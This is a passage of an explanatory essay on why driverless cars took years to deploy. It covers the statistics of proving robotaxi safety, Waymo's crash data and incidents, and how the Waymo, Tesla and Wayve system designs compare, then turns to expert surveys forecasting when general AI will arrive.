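Even after a company builds a sufficiently reliable car, it has to show that the car is reliable, which is slow for the same reason that the last nines of reliability are slow to achieve. In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. At the time, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven.

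Suppose driverless cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, *r* = 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. Their chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very nearly *e*^(−*rn*). A record with no deaths is convincing at 95% confidence only if cars no safer than humans would achieve it less than 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

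The distance a test needs is inversely proportional to the rate of the event being tested for. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test for injuries needs about a seventieth of the miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, with the time the same 100 cars would need to drive each distance.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
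| To show the cars are no worse, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| To show the cars are 20% better, if they really are | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million. The distances in the bottom row are longer because some deaths, injuries and crashes will occur, and it takes many of them to tell a rate of 0.87 from a rate of 1.09. Those distances also use a 95% confidence level, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

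Waymo's fleet now has far more than 100 cars and drives 275 million miles in about a year and a half. By June 2026 it had driven almost exactly that far in total, but the company says it still has too few miles to run a separate statistical test on deaths. The total also combines miles from many versions of the software. Lorenzo Strigini, in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, the count should restart with each major update and each new city. Waymo pools the miles from different versions, as safety researchers commonly do, because no single version has driven far enough.

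Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before launch by test driving alone. They recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios and limited public pilots. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence only about the kinds of crash that humans have already had. Driverless cars may also cause new kinds, so companies have to start with few cars on few streets, and this gradual rollout takes years however good the software is.

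### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo has driven far enough to compare its crash and injury rates with those of human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It had about three crashes in the last group, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The company based the comparison on all human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of street in the same five areas, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

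Waymo chose the method, so independent checks matter. One comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government until a rule change in 2025, but people don't report about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas drove 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways.

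Waymo's crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate varied by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. None of the reported crashes was fatal, but this is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, because human drivers on those streets would have been in only about one over 50 million miles.

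Much of the improvement is at intersections. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction there. In the newer company data, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, and Teoh and colleagues found that in most of these another vehicle had run into the Waymo.

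The most serious objection to the injury figures is that driverless cars are often empty, with nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using federal crash reports from all operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. They can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, though, because its airbags open whether or not anybody is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

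The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. No one knows how many miles drunk people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a rate for sober drivers alone. They can, however, account for the age of the car. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

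Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on city streets. They do not cover freeways or snow, and their results cannot be applied to Tesla or Zoox. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published the mileage they needed.

### School buses and emergency scenes

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, but the violations continued. By late January 2026 Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's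 nine, as Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

Waymo's safety chief said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week. Assuming 2,000 a week over the roughly 20 weeks of the school year to that point, and no violations beyond those 32, the cars were right more than 99.9% of the time, or three nines. Both districts still asked Waymo to stop giving rides when children were traveling to and from school.

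In one of the Austin violations, on January 12, the car correctly stopped for the school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

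On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the software fix had worked, since most of the school bus violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is true, Waymo still needed several months after the first fix to get its cars to follow school bus rules that student drivers learn in their first lessons.

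NHTSA is also investigating a January 23 collision in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a stopped vehicle near her school. The car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison starts when the child appeared, so it leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time, which NHTSA is also investigating.

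In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to robotaxi companies about emergency scenes. His agency had documented driverless cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Stumpf, in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, quotes Morrison's view that such scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". Morrison is right about fleets, which meet these scenes constantly, although an individual driver meets few. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, someone may die without the death appearing in any crash statistic.

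### Permission, cost and trust

Regulators have delayed some services, including freeway rides in California and taxis without safety drivers in London, but regulation is a weaker explanation for the slow progress before 2023. Waymo was already running a public driverless service near Phoenix in 2021, yet its driverless cars covered only about 330,000 miles that year, calculated from the crash rate and count that Teoh and colleagues give. That is about as far as 30 private cars drive in a year. Waymo already had permission to operate there, so it must have had other reasons to keep the service small.

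Cost was probably one reason for the delay. Karpathy argued that Waymo had so few cars because they were not yet economical, counting the vehicles, their upkeep and the staff who support them. He also suspected that remote operators were doing more than riders realized, though he admitted he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. At one request every 200 miles, remote help is unlikely to be the main expense. The division that includes Waymo still loses far more than it earns. A company that loses money on its rides has little reason to build tens of thousands of cars, even if regulators would allow them.

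Waymo expands city by city partly because of depots and permits, and partly as a safety precaution. On average, its safety carries over well from one city to the next. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Its handling of local details carries over less well. After the Austin violations, Waymo met with the school district to collect data on the light patterns of the district's buses. Waymo will also have to handle snow in Denver, one of its newest cities, and the five areas in its safety data get hardly any.

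A single rare event can end a robotaxi business, as a collision did for Cruise. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its first account, which Cruise disputed. Within 14 months, General Motors had given up on robotaxis.

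Teoh and colleagues judge that this Cruise collision and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and end both companies' programs. Crash statistics did not decide the outcome for Cruise. They found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without the company's mileage nobody can say whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly afterwards, so the collision hurt Cruise much more than it delayed the field.

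Public tolerance for driverless cars is still low. After Waymo cars hit animals in San Francisco, residents protested, and city supervisor Jackie Fielder asked California lawmakers to let communities vote on whether to allow driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. If voters demand that driverless cars be ten times safer than human drivers, the cars will need another nine of reliability, which would take about two more years by Karpathy's rule.

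## Research directions in driving and the years they cost or saved

Every company that tried to build a driverless car faced the same rare events and wary public, but they built different systems. Waymo gave its cars laser sensors and detailed maps. Tesla relied on cameras. Wayve, founded in 2017, built its system around a single neural network, software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Driving is therefore one of the few fields where outsiders can compare different research directions pursued at the same time toward the same goal.

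### One scene, three designs

Suppose a car is traveling at 25 miles per hour when a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van, 12 meters ahead. The car covers about 11 meters a second and needs about 9 meters to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road. That leaves a little over a quarter of a second to detect her and start braking.

The oldest of the three designs splits driving into perception, prediction and planning. The car uses cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off objects) and a detailed map of lanes, curbs and traffic lights. The perception module turns these inputs into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 12 meters ahead moving left at 4 meters per second. The prediction module estimates the cyclist's likely paths over the next few seconds, and the planning module chooses a path for the car that avoids them, in this case by braking. Engineers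 train perception on scenes that people have labeled and prediction on recordings of traffic, while early planners consisted largely of hand-written rules.

Lidar measures a cyclist's distance directly, even in the dark. A modular design is weakest where one module passes information to the next. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, programmers of early systems decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If they didn't include whether a cyclist is glancing over her shoulder, the planner never gets that information, even if the camera recorded it clearly. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *EMMA* that engineers design these handovers around particular situations, so they may work poorly in new places.

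A camera-based design with learned perception does without lidar and most of the map. A neural network works out from video around the car which space is occupied and how everything is moving, and a separate planner then chooses the path. Tesla built its system roughly this way until a few years ago. Engineers train the network on images for which they already know the right answer. The network has to infer the cyclist's distance from the picture, and a modest error can be serious. If it puts her at 15 meters, and the car brakes just hard enough to stop in that distance and doesn't adjust, it will still be doing about 11 miles per hour when it reaches her. Glare or darkness may also hide her, and the car has no other kind of sensor to catch the mistake.

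An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a driving decision without a hand-designed list of objects in between. EMMA, a research model that Waymo built on Google's Gemini, takes in up to four frames of video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It outputs, also as text, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, which other software converts into steering and braking. Its basic training requires only recordings that show where a human driver went next, so it will brake for the cyclist if drivers braked in enough similar recordings.

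EMMA can use details that no programmer thought to list. It slowed for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. But the fastest version that Hwang and colleagues describe produces only three plans a second, which is too slow for this cyclist. EMMA is also hard to check. It can describe the objects around it and give a reason for its decision, but that reason is not guaranteed to match the path it chooses.

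### What the companies' papers measured

Hwang and colleagues trained the strongest version of EMMA on 24 million scenarios from 203,000 hours of driving, about 355 times the hours in Waymo's public motion dataset. They compared its planned paths with the ones human drivers took. Over five seconds, EMMA's error was 0.54 meters, compared with 0.63 for Wayformer, the better of two specialized Waymo models. The specialized models had an easier task because their inputs drew on lidar and on software that could look ahead in each recording.

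EMMA's advantage came from more data and from writing out its reasoning before choosing a path. Without either, its error was 0.68 meters, worse than Wayformer's. The extra data reduced the error to 0.61 meters, and the reasoning reduced it further to 0.54. Most of the benefit of reasoning came from naming the important objects and the intended maneuver, while describing the weather and the road added nothing.

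EMMA also set a record on nuScenes, a public test, with an average error of 0.32 meters, or 0.29 with extra data. But a simple program that uses no images and only extends the car's recent motion had an error of 0.35 meters, so a good score on nuScenes is weak evidence that a model can drive. Both tests are also open-loop, which means that the model predicts a path but the test doesn't measure what would happen if the car followed it.

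In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. The researchers also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model drives in a simulator and other road users can react. They counted a 30-second simulation as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the training computing, *C*, increased. So did prediction error, which fit the curve *aC*^(−*b*) + *k*, where *k* is the error that more computing does not remove.

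They also found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as much data. For the same computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, possibly because the less common driving situations appear only in large amounts of data.

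This study shows that a modular system also improves with scale. It is sometimes read as support for end-to-end driving, but its models received a list of objects from a perception module, not raw images. The floor *k* is more relevant to the dispute. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether it came from the unpredictability of traffic, limited data or information lost between perception and planning. If lost information is the cause, an end-to-end network could get below the modular system's floor.

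*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar flattening in performance at only about 20,000 scenes, for models that learned to imitate drivers in a simplified simulator. EMMA, which works from images, was still improving at 24 million examples, but the models and tests differ too much to attribute its continued improvement to images alone.

### How the designs converged

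Companies that began with different designs now build similar ones. Waymo once maintained many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead describes a system with three large parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. Another, which Waymo trained using Gemini, handles scenes that need broader knowledge, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane looks clear. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

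Waymo now trains its system end to end too, meaning that an error in the final path during training leads to corrections in all three parts. It has kept an explicit list of objects, and separate software checks each proposed path before the car follows it. In the cyclist scene, the fast part can locate her without waiting for the slow one, and the checking software should reject any path that runs through her.

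Tesla first built its driving software from modules, then replaced its old code with an end-to-end network around 2023. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that the company had liked modules because they were easier to debug, but had struggled to put human values into code. For example, the code had to determine how far a car should swing toward oncoming traffic to give a cyclist room.

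Wayve also describes its system as one network, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI says this sub-system probably does some of the same work as Waymo's fast part, and argues that without the fast part, Waymo's design would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in March 2025 that the field had no consensus on whether a single component was best.

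Waymo still rejects pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said they could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's view carries weight because it has tried such systems, but Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favor Waymo, which has the longest record.

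### The first rides with nobody in the driver's seat

Waymo's public driverless service dates from October 2020, but Tesla's start date is less clear. Its Austin cars carried an employee, either in the passenger seat or behind the wheel, from the launch in June 2025. In December Musk confirmed tests with no employee or passengers in the car, according to Ya Libnan's *Tesla shares close at 2025 high after Musk confirms driverless Robotaxi tests* (2025).

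Tesla began public robotaxi rides in Austin with no employee aboard on January 22, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that day. Elluswamy said that only "a few" cars would run this way at first. Riders' video then showed Tesla cars with monitors inside following the robotaxis, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* and The Drive (2026), so Tesla was still supervising at least some of the rides from the road.

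The end of that supervision is harder to date. In June Tesla announced unsupervised service throughout the Austin area, where it had about 50 cars and Waymo had more than 250, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). The best outside evidence is from August, when a website that collects riders' reports had tracked 170 Austin rides over two weeks, none with a monitor, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Tesla also lets remote staff drive its cars, while other companies' remote staff usually only advise the software. Remote operators were driving in two of Tesla's Austin crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

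Wayve still has a safety driver in each of its London cars. During a demonstration just before the September launch, a safety driver briefly took over near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Neither Wayve nor Uber could give a date for removing the drivers.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction at the start | Modules, lidar, radar, detailed maps | Cameras, separate planner | One learned network |
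| Direction now | Three large parts trained together, same sensors, path checker | Cameras, one network | One network with a safety subsystem |
| Start | 2009 | 2015, its first promise of full autonomy | 2017 |
| First public rides with no employee aboard | October 2020 | January 2026 | None yet |
| Years from start | About 11 | About 10 | 9 and counting |
| Reach in autumn 2026 | 13 to 15 US cities, depending on the count | Parts of six US metropolitan areas | London, with safety drivers |

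Tesla has expanded much faster since its first driverless rides than Waymo did after its own. Its cars drove 3.1 million miles without monitors between January 22 and October 18, according to company figures in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars covered about 400,000 miles in 2020 and 2021 combined. But more than two thirds of Tesla's miles were in Austin, and its cars mostly kept to slower streets and avoided highways, as UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports. A Reuters journalist in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a trip that normally takes 20 minutes.

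Tesla reports no injuries over those 3.1 million miles, which is encouraging, but so few miles rule out only an injury crash rate above about one per million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo's rate is about one per 1.5 million miles. Tesla's cars could therefore be safer than Waymo's or nearly 50% more dangerous, so nobody can yet say whether the two companies have reached the same milestone.

### Cheap cameras and expensive lasers

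People drive by sight, without lidar, so cameras must in principle be enough. If they are, carmakers can leave out lidar and make the car cheaper. Tesla has begun offering its two-seat Cybercab, which it also runs as a robotaxi, to selected private buyers for $29,990 plus a required $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

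Cheap sensors also let carmakers collect data from ordinary customers' cars. If five million Teslas each covered 12,000 miles a year, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur 6,000 times a year in that fleet, compared with about 20 times in Waymo's. Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving models need unusually large amounts of data, which makes this advantage more important.

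Cars that don't need detailed maps should also be able to enter new cities sooner. Wayve makes this argument too. It says its system needs neither traditional detailed maps nor hand-written rules and can work with different sets of sensors, not only cameras, according to The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026). Tesla's expansion to six areas in about eight months is consistent with the argument.

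Supporters of lidar have good answers on cost and maps. Waymo's cars average about 50,000 miles each per year, judging by the fleet's total mileage and size. Over five years, an extra $10,000 of sensors per car would add 4 cents per mile, or about 8 cents per mile with a passenger, since the cars drive nearly half their miles empty. That is a small part of a taxi fare, though the $10,000 would matter much more to someone buying a private car. Maps no longer seem to hold Waymo back much. It opened in three new cities at once in September 2026, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that its software keeps the maps up to date and treats them as one more input, like a sensor.

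The dispute over data is closer. The scaling study used 5.6 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in less than two weeks, so both companies have plenty of ordinary driving data. Tesla's advantage is in collecting data on rare events, provided that its cars recognize and save them. But a recording of a customer driving doesn't show what the software would have done alone. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", because some problems appear only when the software has full responsibility. Tesla's driverless record is too short to refute that, but its rides in six areas show that a company can get from driver assistance to a limited driverless service.

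Safety is the strongest argument for lidar. Radar can detect objects through heavy rain or fog, and lidar gives exact distances when a camera image is poor. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's models were far better at perception with all three sensors than with one or more removed. But Waymo ran that comparison on its own system, and a company that had worked with cameras alone for a decade might get better results from them. The extra sensors help the cyclist behind the van only once part of her is in view. Until then, the best protection is to slow down near parked vans, which cars with any of the three designs can learn to do.

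### How much of the gap direction explains

Waymo began carrying the public without an employee aboard five years and three months before Tesla did. Google had also started about six years earlier, so the gap alone doesn't show that choosing cameras slowed Tesla down. Measured from each company's start, Tesla was slightly faster, but starting later gave it better neural networks and computers, and Waymo had shown that the goal was possible.

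Companies with similar sensors also reached this stage at very different times. Cruise and Zoox both used lidar, but Cruise reached it in June 2022 and Zoox in September 2025. Zoox was nearly five years behind Waymo, almost as far behind as Tesla. If money, management and vehicle design can put one lidar company that far behind another, they could also explain most of Tesla's delay.

The companies also had different aims. Waymo wanted a car that needed no driver, while Tesla could earn money from driver assistance for years before it solved the harder problem. The hardware Tesla chose for driver assistance may have held it back. Until 2023 its cars used cameras of about 1.2 megapixels, and it has told owners of cars with an older computer that the computer cannot support unsupervised driving. Part of the delay may therefore come from poor cameras and slow computers, which Tesla could have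 improved without changing its research direction.

The amount of risk a company tolerates can also move its launch date by years. By Karpathy's rule, a company willing to accept ten times as many failures can launch about two years sooner. Tesla's Austin fleet of 30 or fewer cars had seven reported collisions by mid-October 2025. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, considered that too many for a fleet with a supervisor in every car to prevent crashes. Tesla may have launched at a lower standard of safety than Waymo did, in which case the real gap is longer than five years.

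Even so, research direction probably explains some of the gap. Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and the Chinese operators all used lidar, and no company had opened a public driverless service without it before 2026. This pattern across several companies is better evidence than Waymo's lead over Tesla, though Tesla was the only large company trying to build a driverless service with cameras alone. Lidar probably brought the first service forward by one to five years. Five is a reasonable upper limit because a camera-only service existed by January 2026, and it might have come earlier if Google had spent its money on cameras instead.

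The later difference in size is much weaker evidence about research direction. Waymo kept its service tiny for years, then expanded it to half a million rides a week with the same sensors and general approach, so its choice of lidar does not explain why growth took so long.

The value of end-to-end training depends on when a company adopts it. Tesla worked on modules for about eight years without launching a driverless service, then launched one less than three years after switching to end-to-end training. The switch probably saved it time, though its cameras and computers also improved over the same period. The idea was already decades old. ALVINN used a small neural network to steer in 1988, and Nvidia's DAVE-2 did the same with a deeper one in 2016, but neither led directly to a driverless taxi.

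Early end-to-end driving lacked data, computing and pretrained models. When Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA from scratch instead of starting from Gemini, its error on nuScenes rose from 0.32 to 0.37 meters, worse than the program that saw no images. If Google had relied entirely on end-to-end driving in 2009, its cars would probably have reached the public later than 2020. A company that still refused to use end-to-end driving in 2023 may have lost years.

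## What surveys of experts say about general AI

No AI system yet meets a definition of general AI that most experts accept, so evidence about when it will arrive starts with what informed people expect. Early polls were small. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked prominent figures in AI when there would be a 50% chance that general AI exists. The average of the 18 answers was 2099. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and Rodney Brooks the latest, 2200. Ford's poll is now mainly of historical interest, because later surveys reached far more people and expectations have changed a lot.

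### How answers become a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of large surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 authors, offered each a $50 reward and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate.

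Half of those who answered the HLMI question gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The two forms produced different curves, even though they measure the same belief. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent to the first form gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, compared with 40 years for the second form.

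After curve fitting and averaging, the two forms of the question gave waits of 17 and 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Their median of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The shape of this curve depends on two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually misses the third, sometimes badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

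The method of averaging matters much more. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities. Suppose three people give an event a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by 2040. The mean is 34% but the median is 10%. If the same people give 10%, 95% and 100% for 2080, the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. Compared with the median, the mean makes both early and very late arrival look more likely. Adamczewski found this pattern in the answers about HLMI, all occupations and each of four single occupations.

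Neither method is clearly right. A confident minority can move the mean, while the median doesn't reflect how extreme anyone's answer is. Adamczewski chose the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which gives extreme answers more influence, but so many people answered 0% or 100% that the calculation doesn't work.

| Method | Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
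|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (AI Impacts) | All tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean (AI Impacts) | All occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median (Adamczewski) | Both questions, equal weight | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for all occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116. His median of 2073 is 26 years later than the HLMI median, partly because he switched to the median and partly because he pooled the HLMI answers with the much later answers about occupations. These choices also have a large effect on the early dates. A government preparing for a one-in-five chance could get either 2031 or 2048 from the same survey.

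A single date doesn't show how widely experts disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. Researchers don't seem to realize how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### The surveys from 2016 to 2024

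AI Impacts has run the survey four times with nearly identical questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which went to 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences. AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth in December 2024 and posted the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarizes these results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

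| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median for HLMI | Median for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analyzed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The median forecast date for HLMI changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then shifted 13 years earlier over the 14 months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 18 in little more than two years. The newest answers are now two years old, so they don't reflect later developments in AI.

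The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved much less. It was about 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022, and 2027 in 2023. Even when the typical date was more than 40 years away, the combined forecast gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving within a decade.

The 2023 survey reached a wider group of researchers than the one before, but respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider group doesn't explain the 13-year jump. Both surveys also asked when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. Those dates moved earlier by an average of only one year, and eleven of them moved later. The jump therefore doesn't seem to come from a reassessment of what AI would soon be able to do, which suggests that a general impression of faster progress drove much of the change.

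The answers about specific tasks also fit poorly with the HLMI date. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, or about 2040, which is compatible with HLMI in 2047. But they expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, for AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. If HLMI means that machines do every task better than people, it shouldn't arrive before AI can do all of these tasks. One could answer that HLMI doesn't require solving such problems, because mathematicians hardly ever solve them either.

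Before 2022, some expert forecasts moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019. Those new to such surveys gave a 50% chance that machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Anyone extrapolating from that group would have expected the date to keep getting later, just before forecasts moved much earlier.

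### Tasks, occupations and truck drivers

The HLMI question covers every task, and the occupations question applies the same standard to every job. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations are unlikely to explain the gap in their forecasts. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities.

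First, only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations may have allowed for war or collapse. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The HLMI forecast reaches 80% by 2110. To bring that down to 50%, respondents would have to think there was more than a one-in-three chance that a disaster would permanently stop AI progress before then.

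The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named work in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally base their date for all occupations on it, while people asked about "every task" may think only of AI in general. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, although both questions were only about feasibility.

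Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what the world would look like between the two dates. Taken together, the survey answers describe machines that do everything better than people, including AI research, and then take two more generations to become capable of every job. Hardly anyone can believe that, so it is more likely that most researchers had no settled view and formed a different one as they answered each question.

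The answers about occupations are also sharply divided. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave a probability near zero by 2080 or 2100, while another gave one near 100%. The median date, in the early 22nd century, falls between these groups and matches the opinion of few people in either. Adamczewski also found seven academic papers that cited the median date for tasks or the one for occupations, and six of them gave only the date for tasks.

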